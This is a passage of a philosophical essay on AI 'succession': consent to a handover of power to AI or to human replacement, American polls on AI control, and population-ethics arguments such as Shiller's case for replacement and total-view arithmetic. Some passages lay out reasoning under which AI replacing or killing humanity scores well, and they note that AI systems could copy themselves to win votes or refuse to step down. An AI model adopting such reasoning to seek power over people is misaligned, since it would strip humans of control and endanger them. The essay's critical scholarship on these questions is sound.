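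A majority vote avoids giving each person a veto, but somebody has to decide who can vote. Even a unanimous American vote would leave out about 96% of humanity. There are also limits on what a majority can approve. A town can vote to build a road through someone's garden if it pays for the land, but it has no authority to kill the owner. Similarly, a worldwide majority might have the authority to approve a handover, but not a replacement in which dissenters die.

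Having representatives decide is the most realistic option, since governments already accept grave risks on their citizens' behalf, including the risk of nuclear war. But John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that the people only delegate power to a legislature, so it can't transfer the power to make laws to anyone else. Governments do let central banks and courts make some decisions, but they can take that power back by changing the law. If Locke was right, a parliament could let AI systems make many decisions but couldn't give them permanent authority.

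When doctors treat an unconscious patient, they rely on hypothetical consent, assuming she would agree if she could. Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, argued that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, an owner who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning its value, doesn't have to sell it at that price on Wednesday. Hypothetical consent can help show that a policy is reasonable, which is roughly how Scanlon uses it. But doctors rely on it because the patient can't answer, and that reason doesn't apply to most of the people succession would affect.

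Barnett's proposal that humans could transfer power to AI systems through legal and economic processes relies on a large number of small agreements. Its best philosophical support is Nozick's example of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. If a million fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch him, he ends up much richer than anyone else, and Nozick thinks nobody can complain, because every fan chose to pay. Similarly, shareholders might appoint AI managers and customers might prefer what those managers sell, until AI systems controlled most of the world's wealth.

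But only the people who make each of these agreements consent to it. If everyone else in a village sells to a developer, the last resident keeps her house but loses her neighbours, the local shop and the school. Nozick himself limited property rights, holding that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. A handover through the market would breach a similar limit if it left people who owned no AI systems without any way to make a living.

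### Consent to something unpredictable

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, thinks nobody can give informed consent to superintelligence. He made his case on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, and a forum user transcribed parts of it in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*. The host, Steven Bartlett, said he wouldn't drink from a cup that had a 1% chance of killing him, even for a billion dollars. Yampolskiy answered that superintelligence would be worse because everyone would die, so the decision wouldn't be Bartlett's to make. He then argued that people can consent to an experiment only if they understand what they are consenting to. Because nobody can explain or predict these systems, he said, consent is impossible and the experiment "can never be run ethically".

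Consent doesn't require knowing the outcome. Volunteers can consent to the first human trial of a drug even though neither they nor the researchers know what the drug will do. The volunteers need to understand that the effects are uncertain, how bad they could be and how to leave the trial. By that standard, people could consent to the risk of superintelligence without knowing how it will turn out.

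Still, a drug trial is much safer. Researchers usually test the drug on animals first, then give small doses to a few people and stop if something goes wrong. With superintelligence, experts don't agree even roughly on the odds of disaster, and nobody could withdraw. So people might be able to consent to it one day, but they would need far better information than anyone has now. Yampolskiy would reject this weaker conclusion because he thinks no amount of research will make it possible to control a superintelligence indefinitely. His argument therefore depends mainly on a claim about computer science, not on the nature of consent.

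The argument also works better against gambling on a benevolent handover than against deliberate replacement. In a handover, people would have to guess what the AI systems would do with their power. People who agreed to a deliberate replacement would already know the most important fact, that humans would die out.

### Sutton on voluntary change

When Patel worried about beings that people don't fully understand gaining so much power so quickly, Sutton replied that most people have little influence over what happens anyway, and that even as a citizen he often feels that nation states are out of control. Later, discussing which principles should guide the future, he said that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point.

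The first remark is true, but it doesn't show that people have no claim to a say. Most people had no say over nuclear weapons either, and many would call that a wrong in itself. The remark also leaves out the kinds of control that ordinary people do have. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can have control at one level and lack it at another. An electrician in Ohio has almost no influence on nuclear strategy, but she largely decides where she lives, whom she marries and what she does on Saturdays. Sutton himself made a similar distinction when he told Patel that people's own lives and families are much more controllable than the universe.

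A handover would take away the control that the electrician shares with other voters over the largest decisions. A violent replacement would also take away her control over her own life. Chin and colleagues note that some people deny that humanity can lose control, because they think it never had any. The subtitle of Faggella's interview with Sutton expresses the same idea. But groups can set and achieve goals too, as humanity did when it eradicated smallpox.

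Sutton's second remark may concede the objection, depending on how he meant it. If he thinks succession is acceptable only if it is voluntary, he has conceded almost everything. The first step of his own argument is that nobody can speak for humanity, so nobody could consent on its behalf, and he expects succession to happen anyway. His wording, "maybe we should also seek for things to be voluntary", suggests a weaker view. He may only hope that change will be voluntary, but even then he accepts that imposing it on people would be a serious drawback, which he didn't weigh when he encouraged people to think positively about succession.

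Sutton may instead have meant that each person should be free to decide whether to merge with AI, work alongside it or live as before. This would fit his preference for decentralised cooperation. But a developer who chooses to build a superintelligence can impose enormous changes on people who chose to live as before. To protect their choices, somebody would need the power to stop the developer, and Sutton opposes that kind of centralised control. He didn't tell Patel how change could stay voluntary without such control.

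### What Americans tell pollsters

Nobody has asked humanity as a whole about succession, but pollsters have asked Americans related questions. The most relevant survey is from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, that several companies intend to build it, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

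In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% of respondents thought that developers should never build superhuman AI (30%) or should build it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable. Yet 67% expected somebody to build it, so many respondents expected something they didn't want. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted developers to go ahead as quickly as possible.

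Three days after publishing these results, the institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. More than 100,000 people have signed it. The statement makes public support a separate condition from safety, so its signatories can object to a superintelligence that scientists consider safe if the public doesn't want it. But it doesn't specify how much buy-in would be enough, in which countries, or how to measure it.

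More recent polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI also found a great deal of concern. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, published a poll in October 2026 on the pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of adults thought the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

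In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The poll also found that 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. It surveyed 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

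None of these polls included a question about whether people would accept a handover or a replacement. The closest was probably a question in a 2025 survey of 1,509 US adults about how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans". Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% were at least somewhat concerned and 25% were not at all concerned. This suggests that most people would dislike a hostile takeover, but they might feel differently about a takeover that gave them a comfortable retirement.

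Bryson Gillette also asked respondents to rate reasons not to develop superhuman AI. The possibility that it would replace human decision-making was a good reason for 65%, and the possibility of human extinction was a good reason for 66%. Another 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop it. Few of them can have been committed successionists. More likely, the question confused people by asking about "bad reasons not to" do something, especially since only 48% of the respondents who knew least about AI called extinction a good reason.

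Even a perfectly worded poll would be neither consent nor refusal. Consenting means giving up a claim of one's own, and someone who answers a pollster gives up nothing. They also can't give up the claims of the millions of people the pollster didn't call. Respondents know their answers won't decide anything, so they have little reason to study the question first.

Their answers also depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. According to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. People also seem to want a ban less when the question is broader. When CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about AI in general in September 2026, very few wanted to stop it completely,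 according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

People may also hold strong views without acting on them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People also neglect dangers they feel powerless to affect, so it would be wrong to take this low ranking as silent agreement. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

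The polls show that most Americans want humans to stay in control, whatever they use ChatGPT for. This refutes one possible defence of successionism, that by using AI products people have accepted the prospect of succession. The polls provide little evidence about what the other 96% of humanity wants.

### The costs of refusal

People who would benefit from superintelligence can also object that they didn't consent to a delay. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it by ten years might lead to hundreds of millions of preventable deaths. A ban would also stop researchers from doing work they want to do. Since building superintelligence and delaying it would both affect people who never agreed, the lack of consent may seem to count equally against both.

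Most people think harming someone is different from failing to help them. A dying patient may agree to take an experimental drug that has a 10% chance of killing him, but he may not put it in the water supply, even if that is the only way he can get it in time, because he cannot accept the risk on everyone else's behalf. Some philosophers reject the distinction between harming and failing to help, and would have to compare the total gains and losses instead, which is a question for population ethics.

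Nozick's account of risk suggests what a society that refuses superintelligence would owe the people who lose out from the refusal. He thought people may forbid someone with epilepsy to drive but should compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. In his view, they owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on unwilling people. The difference is that driving is a normal part of life, and a person who can't drive is at a serious disadvantage.

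An AI company that wants to build a superintelligence seems more like the roulette player, because few people need to build one to live a normal life. The patient is more like the man with epilepsy, because he loses his chance of a cure so that other people can be safer. If so, a society could forbid superintelligence but would owe its patients a serious effort to find cures by other means. For example, Yampolskiy suggests that companies build narrow AI tools for specific problems, such as curing breast cancer, and make billions from those. No one knows whether narrow tools could provide most of the medical benefits that superintelligence might, and the less they could provide, the stronger the patient's complaint would be.

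### Children, descendants and machines

Another reply is that every generation already gives way to successors it didn't approve. Nobody votes on whether other people may have children, although those children will one day run the country and may reject their grandparents' beliefs.

But children take power slowly. They spend about eighteen years under rules that older people made, and when they grow up, the older people keep their property and their votes until they die. A handover to AI systems would be much easier to justify to living people if everyone now alive kept their rights for life and the systems gained power only as people died. It would also take most of a century, and few successionists expect to wait that long. This reply holds even if AI systems are humanity's children in some deeper sense, because even human children have no right to take over their parents' house while the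 parents still live in it.

Successionists can also say that a vote among living people would exclude those with the most at stake, namely future people and the AI systems themselves. It would, but future people can't vote for succession either. Anyone representing them would probably have reason to oppose it, since future humans would inherit no power after a handover and would never exist after a replacement. Existing AI systems might have interests that people ought to respect, but a right to decent treatment wouldn't entitle them to rule. And if AI systems could vote, one that could quickly copy itself could win an election by making enough copies.

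A harder question is how far living people can decide for their descendants. Locke argued that a father can't bind his children by any agreement, because once they grow up they are as free as he was. If so, even a unanimous vote today couldn't authorise a permanent handover to AI, because it would also bind people born later.

Successionists can use the same argument to say that living people have no authority to rule out succession forever. A reader of the forum post *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* commented that people should think very carefully before making irreversible changes, but that ruling out every possible form of successionism now would be illegitimate. A reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggested the slogan "Let future people choose AI, not us" for the opposing side.

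These two readers can both be right. If people ban superintelligence this century, their descendants can repeal the ban and build one in the next, but if people hand over power to AI systems, their descendants can't take it back unless the systems let them. Waiting still isn't entirely neutral, since children who grow up under a ban might learn to fear AI more than they should, and people who die in the meantime lose whatever it would have given them.

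### A replacement that everyone chose

Suppose that after generations of debate, every human agreed to have no more children and to leave the world to AI systems they had come to know and admire. The AI systems would look after the last people, who would live in comfort and die of old age. The objection from consent would not apply, because nobody would lose anything they hadn't freely given up. Anyone who still thought this replacement was wrong would need a different reason, such as the value of humanity's survival.

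In practice, a free choice would be very unlikely to lead to replacement. If one person in a thousand wanted to continue having children, and nobody stopped them, a population of eight billion would leave about eight million people to carry on, probably as many as were alive when farming began. Humans would then coexist with AI. They would die out by choice only if practically everyone chose it, in every generation until the last. A majority that wanted to be replaced could stop having children itself, but to complete the replacement it would have to force everyone else to stop too.

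The choice would also have to be free of manipulation. If an old man leaves everything to a carer who decides which visitors he sees, a court can overturn his will. AI systems that stood to inherit the world might be far more persuasive than any carer, and if people had spent their lives asking those systems for advice, it would be hard to tell whether the replacement was the people's idea or the systems'. People who agreed only because they thought succession was inevitable wouldn't have made a free choice either, though Kay and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of them might sincerely believe they had.

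Even if living people agreed to hand control to AI permanently, their consent might not justify it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, which this choice would end. Many philosophers find this too paternalistic, since people often make binding commitments. But a permanent handover would bind everyone born afterwards, while a lifelong vow binds only the person who takes it.

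Each generation could give its own consent if people gave AI systems power for, say, thirty years at a time and voted on whether to renew it. But the vote would matter only if the AI systems would step down after losing it, in which case humans would still have the final say and the handover would be incomplete. Once people could no longer take the power back, the AI systems would be ruling with the consent of one generation, even after everyone in it had died.

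## Whether replacement is a harm: what population ethics says

If every human freely chose to have no more children and to leave the world to AI systems, the change would not be forced on anyone. The outcome might still be bad, because the humans who would otherwise have been born would never live. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different individuals exist, covers whether that is a loss and whether happy machines could make up for it.

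### Whose welfare counts

The simplest theory is the total view, on which the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of welfare, whoever has it. Welfare means how well a life goes for the individual who lives it, and a life with welfare above zero is worth living. If *n* individuals ever live, the value of the outcome is

*W* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

On this view, a couple who have a happy child make the world better, other things being equal, and so does a company that builds a happy AI.

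The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known objection to the total view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Ten billion people with 100 units of welfare each have a trillion units in total. Two trillion people with one unit each have two trillion, so their world is better on the total view, although their lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. To illustrate such lives, he imagined people who never suffer but have only muzak and potatoes.

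AI makes such a population easier to imagine. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of an economy of emulated human minds, many of which would exist for only minutes or hours to do a single task. A huge total of AI welfare might come from lives like these.

Some philosophers avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount, the critical level, from the welfare in each life before adding up the total. Suppose the critical level is 2. Ten trillion AI minds with 80 units of welfare each then contribute 780 trillion. The same 800 trillion units spread over 800 trillion brief copies, with one unit each, contribute minus 800 trillion. The drawback of this view is its implication that creating someone whose life is good but below the critical level makes the world worse.

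Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. In the narrow form, only people who already exist count, so a couple who decide not to have a child deprive nobody.

Parfit's non-identity problem challenges the narrow form. Suppose a government decides to burn all its coal. The policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so two hundred years later everyone alive owes their existence to it. They endure floods and heat, but their lives are worth living, and under a cleaner policy they would never have been born. The policy is therefore not worse for any of them, and the people alive when it began got cheap energy. Most people still think something was wrong with the policy.

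Wide person-affecting views solve this by counting a good life as a benefit to the person who lives it, even though she would not have been worse off had she never existed. The coal policy is then worse because the people who exist under it benefit less than the different people who would have existed under a cleaner policy. But if existence can be a benefit, AI systems can receive it too. A wide view that adds up all such benefits ranks outcomes much as the total view does, although Parfit later favoured a version that also considers how much each individual benefits.

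Many people hold a further belief that fits none of these theories neatly. They think a couple have a strong reason not to conceive a child who would live in agony, but no corresponding reason to conceive one who would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It seems to protect humans from being outweighed by happy machines, since creating happy machines would count for nothing. Mogensen uses small cases like this one to show that the protection is weaker than it looks:

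| Outcome | Afryea's welfare | Beom-seok's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the same two people have more welfare in total and share it equally. If C were worse than A, B would be worse than A too, so C is not worse than A. But Afryea, the only person who exists in both A and C, has lost a unit. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out losses, and he rejects it for that reason. Others accept it. Suppose they are right, and put humanity in Afryea's place and a population of AI systems in Beom-seok's. Creating the AI systems could then cancel out a loss to humans, even for someone who sees no value in creating happy machines.

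### A worked example

A numerical example shows how far these theories disagree. Let one unit be a year of good human life. Eight billion living people with an average of 40 years left have 0.32 trillion units to come. Suppose that future humans would have 8 trillion units (100 billion people living 80 years each) and that AI systems using all the available resources would have 800 trillion. Both figures are invented. In the coexistence outcome, humans keep 2% of the resources, which is enough for their full 8 trillion.

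| Outcome (trillions of units) | Living people | Future humans | AI systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans continue alone | 0.32 | 8 | 0 | 8.32 |
| AI systems kill and replace everyone | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| AI systems replace humans after people live out childless lives | 0.32 | 0 | 800 | 800.32 |
| Coexistence | 0.32 | 8 | 784 | 792.32 |

On the total view, peaceful replacement is best and humans continuing alone is by far the worst. If only living people count, the relevant scores are in the first column, where killing everyone scores 0 and the other three outcomes tie at 0.32. These scores leave out whatever people would lose by having no children or giving up control.

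The total view ranks killing everyone below peaceful replacement, but only by 0.32 trillion units, or 0.04% of the AI systems' welfare. This margin depends on how much welfare the AI systems would lose by waiting. If their welfare were spread evenly over 100,000 years and they had to wait 40 years to begin, they would lose 0.32 trillion units, exactly as much as living people have left, which would erase the margin. If they could start at once and leave people a small share of the resources, they would lose much less, and killing everyone would remain the worse option.

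If humans in the coexistence scenario handed all decisions over to AI systems but kept their 2%, the total would still be 792.32, because on the total view control matters only through its effects on welfare.

### If AI systems feel nothing

The example assumes that AI systems have welfare, but nobody knows whether they do. Mogensen reports that many philosophers think a being matters morally only if it is sentient, meaning that it can have good or bad experiences. Others think that having preferences might be enough, even without any experience. An AI system could therefore matter morally on the second view but not on the first, if it had preferences but wasn't sentient.

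Let *p* be the chance that the AI systems have welfare. The expected totals are then

peaceful replacement: 0.32 + 800*p*

coexistence: 8.32 + 784*p*

On the total view, coexistence beats peaceful replacement when 8 is greater than 16*p*, or whenever *p* is below 1/2. A supporter of the total view who thinks machine consciousness is slightly less likely than not should therefore want humans to survive. Peaceful replacement beats humans continuing alone once *p* passes 1%, and coexistence does so at any *p* above zero.

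The threshold of 1/2 comes almost entirely from the assumption that AI systems are twice as good as humans at turning resources into welfare. The 2% of resources that humans keep gives them 8 trillion units and would have given AI systems 16 trillion. In general, if AI systems are *k* times as good, coexistence wins when *p* is below 1/*k*. If they were a hundred times as good, *p* would have to be below 1%. If humans needed only 1% of the resources for their 8 trillion, the two would be equally efficient, and coexistence would win unless *p* were exactly 1.

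The calculation also assumes that AI lives would be good if the systems had welfare. Digital minds would be easy to copy, and Mogensen notes that some people think such minds could make the future extremely good or extremely bad. Suppose the AI systems had a 70% chance of being happy and a 30% chance of being equally miserable. Their expected welfare would be the same as if *p* were 40%, and coexistence would be the better option.

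Expected totals also leave out risk. At *p* = 90%, peaceful replacement scores 720.32 and coexistence 713.92, a difference of less than 1%. But replacement carries a 10% chance of leaving only machines that feel nothing, whereas under coexistence there would still be humans. Anyone even mildly averse to that risk would prefer coexistence at values of *p* well above 1/2.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposes a weighted sum of welfare in *Eigenism* (Hendrycks 2026). An agent multiplies each individual's wellbeing by how much of the agent's own identity (its memories, relationships and character) that individual carries. Identical copies split the weight for what they have in common, so making a thousand of them adds little. Utilitarianism is the special case in which everyone has the same weight, and Hendrycks points out that an AI with those weights would willingly let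 itself be replaced by any system that produced slightly more wellbeing. His formula could explain why humans have reason to resist replacement, but it can't show that replacement would be worse overall, because an AI applying the same formula would start from its own identity and might get the opposite answer.

### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues for peaceful replacement without relying on the total view. His argument has five premises:

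1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice.
3. When people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
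4. The land, energy and materials that support humans could support artificial creatures with much better lives.
5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people then living.

He concludes that once such creatures are possible, humans should bring about their own extinction to free resources for them. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the last, or a final generation could have only artificial children. He leaves open whether bringing about extinction is a duty or just "the good and decent thing" to do.

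Shiller defends the first premise only briefly. He argues that if artificial neurons did everything natural ones do, the resulting system would behave like us for similar reasons, and we would be under pressure to accept that it has similar experiences. He concedes that it is very reasonable to think we could never know whether it does. That concession matters more than he allows, because extinction is irreversible and someone would have to choose it while still in doubt.

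The second premise looks less secure than it did in 2017. Shiller imagined engineers choosing each trait of an artificial mind, but today's leading systems acquire much of their character, possibly including human vices, from human writing.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He derives it from the widely accepted principle that people should not enrich themselves in ways that do far greater harm to future generations. Because a different policy would have produced different people (the non-identity problem), this rule must forbid choosing a future with lower wellbeing over one with higher wellbeing, rather than making particular future people worse off. Shiller sees no good reason why such a rule should forbid large losses but not require large gains. He adds that almost every long-term policy does some harm, so if benefits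 could not offset harms, people could hardly do anything.

Even someone who believes in the procreation asymmetry can find this argument hard to resist. A couple with no duty to have a child may still have a reason to have one who will flourish, if they are going to have a child at all. Shiller cites the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child with the best expected life from among those they could have. If somebody is going to inherit the Earth, the same reasoning favours the heirs with the best lives. The asymmetry helps someone resist the argument only if they would be equally content for nobody to inherit the Earth.

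A critic could object to the fourth premise by saying that technology might improve humans instead. Shiller replies that starting from scratch would probably be easier than repairing bodies that did not evolve to be repaired, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. To the objection that some imperfection makes a life better, he answers that designers could give artificial creatures exactly the right amount. He finds it about as plausible, by the same reasoning, that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures.

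The fifth premise concerns people who would have to forgo children. Shiller thinks the last humans need not despair, because they would have one another and their artificial offspring. Danaher gives this some support in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that such offspring could make present lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our own. But many people want children of their own, and a robot might not console them. If childlessness reduced people's remaining welfare by a tenth, each would lose the equivalent of four good years. The combined loss of 0.032 trillion units is trivial beside 800 trillion on the total view, but on the narrow view nothing offsets it.

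Shiller's concessions also weaken his conclusion. He doesn't want to bar anyone from having children, and without a bar some people would have them. He also allows that a "token number" of humans might remain in small communities for the sake of diversity. In both cases, humans would coexist with their successors. His premises give people a reason to have fewer children and make room for happier beings, but little reason to insist that the last few million humans die out.

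### Killing and replacing

Shiller rules out force, but it is less clear that utilitarians can. Utilitarianism combines the total view with the claim that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Peter Singer discussed a small version of the problem, in which a farmer painlessly kills a happy hen and raises an equally happy one that would not otherwise have lived. Total wellbeing stays the same. Singer accepted that animals with no sense of their own future might be replaceable in this way. He denied that people are, because they have plans and want to go on living, and creating someone else whose desires are satisfied doesn't make up for thwarting theirs.

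Singer's defence works against violent replacement, but gradual replacement would not thwart anyone's desire to go on living. It would thwart only the desires of people who want children or want humanity to continue. The defence also depends on counting desires as well as happiness. Singer later came to think that only happiness and suffering matter in themselves. Utilitarians who share that view have to rely on less direct reasons against killing, such as the fear it would cause.

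The philosopher Dale Jamieson applied the argument to everyone in 1984, noting that utilitarians seem unable to object to painlessly killing all living people if equally happy people replace them. Knutsson (2019) develops a version in which someone can kill every sentient being on Earth and replace them with new ones, such as sentient machines, whose total welfare would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that doing so would be right. Knutsson uses the case to defend negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering counts, against the charge that it would require destroying the world. He argues that traditional utilitarianism has an equally ugly implication.

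Utilitarians have three replies. The first is to accept the implication and argue that it is less terrible than it sounds. Knutsson quotes the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who thinks humans should step down for wiser and happier beings and pictures a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Tännsjö may have had a peaceful transition in mind, and Knutsson knows of no passage where Tännsjö favours killing.

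Utilitarians can also say that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Knutsson agrees that a careful, peaceful approach to AI would plausibly be best by their standards, since a violent one could go wrong and others would resist it. In the worked example, killing everyone is not the best option as long as peaceful replacement is available. But if people refused to be replaced, and the only choice was between humans continuing alone and killing them all, killing would have the higher expected total whenever *p* was above about 1%.

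The remaining reply is that utilitarians should train themselves never to consider such acts, because people who consider them usually make things worse. Knutsson answers that killing everyone could still be right by utilitarian standards, whatever habits people ought to have. He adds that the best habits for a dictator or the head of a company might differ from those for everyone else.

These replies are unconvincing as a defence of utilitarianism, but the total view doesn't need them. It ranks outcomes, and someone can accept that ranking while believing, as most critics of imposed risk do, that people have rights that forbid killing them to reach a better outcome.

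### Extinction that kills nobody

If violent replacement is wrong because it violates rights, a replacement that violated nobody's rights might be acceptable. Finneron-Burns comes close to this conclusion in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise people psychologically. She assesses these reasons using contractualism, a family of theories, including Scanlon's, that asks which principles people could reasonably reject.

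Finneron-Burns finds that only the pain, death and trauma are admissible objections to extinction. Contractualists consider the objections that individuals could make on their own behalf, and people who never exist have none. So if people died out peacefully and without distress, they would wrong nobody. But distress might be hard to avoid, because people who knew they were the last generation might find that much of their work had lost its point. She would count that against extinction.

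Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption that possible people can't be harmed by never existing, which they attribute to Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick. If they are right, extinction has victims even when nobody dies early. But this argument would be risky for opponents of replacement, because if possible humans can be harmed by never existing, so can possible AI systems, and in the worked example the AI systems would miss out on a hundred times as much welfare.

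### What living people might gain

Narrow person-affecting views condemn violent replacement, but they do not always recommend caution about AI. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to draw attention to the dangers, works out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) when superintelligence should arrive if only existing people count. He thinks building it is more like having risky heart surgery than playing Russian roulette, because everyone alive is already on course to die, and 170,000 people die every day.

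In his simplest model, people choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it they have 40 years left on average, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

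(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. In the units of the worked example, living people would be risking 0.32 trillion for a chance at 11.2 trillion.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good. Few people would accept a 97% chance of death for a 3% chance of living for centuries. Bostrom partly allows for this in later models, where each extra year of life is worth less than the one before.

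In the more realistic models, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. The best choice also depends on how people value the distant future. If the risk stays at 50%, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, but if people discount future years by 3% a year, it is never to launch. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress to come once researchers can study a finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment.

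The short delays depend on a questionable simplification. The model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, the rate implied by an average of 40 remaining years if the risk never changes. But most people die in old age, so the current death rate is lower. The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of a delay by a factor of about three.

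This matters a great deal for the answer. In the model without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *k* is the rate at which the risk falls. With *m*₀ at 2.5%, *m*₁ at 0.07% and *k* at 10.5% (the continuous equivalent of a tenth a year), people should launch once the risk is below 18.6%, which takes eight months from a start of 20%. With *m*₀ at 0.8%, they should wait until it is about 6.4%, which takes almost eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages, but it would still be years rather than months.

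Bostrom doesn't present the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. His calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations and digital minds, and he says that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself. A reply in the paper's online discussion describes the person-affecting view as one possible component of a more plausible and complicated view. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65.

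Counting future generations makes delaying superintelligence much more valuable. If superintelligence leads either to coexistence or to a dead world, reducing the risk of a dead world by one percentage point is worth about 0.11 trillion units to living people, but 7.9 trillion on the total view, which also counts future generations. The total view would therefore justify a much longer delay, unless the AI systems that killed everyone went on to have good lives.

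Bostrom's argument does not support replacing living people by force, since the benefits he describes go to humans who survive. It could support a handover if a superintelligence that nobody controlled would still give people the medicine. The old and the sick would gain most from an early launch, since they have less time to wait than the young.

### What each view implies

| View | Violent replacement | Gradual replacement | Handover in which humans survive |
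|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Better than humans continuing alone if *p* is above about 1%, but usually worse than gradual replacement | Best outcome if *p* is above 1/2 | Best outcome if *p* is below 1/2 |
| Narrow person-affecting | Terrible | Bad only as far as living people suffer from it | Good if living people gain more than they lose |
| Wide person-affecting, adding up benefits | Much as on the total view | Much as on the total view | Much as on the total view |
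| Procreation asymmetry | Bad for those killed, though greedy neutrality might cancel the loss | Happy AI systems add nothing, and miserable ones count against it | The same, plus any gains or losses to humans |
| Contractualism, as Finneron-Burns applies it | Wrong | Not wrong if nobody suffers for it | Wrong if people could reasonably reject it |

The thresholds for *p* depend on the numbers in the worked example. The handover column assumes that humans keep the resources they need, which they could not guarantee without power. If the AI systems later took those resources, the handover would become one of the two kinds of replacement.

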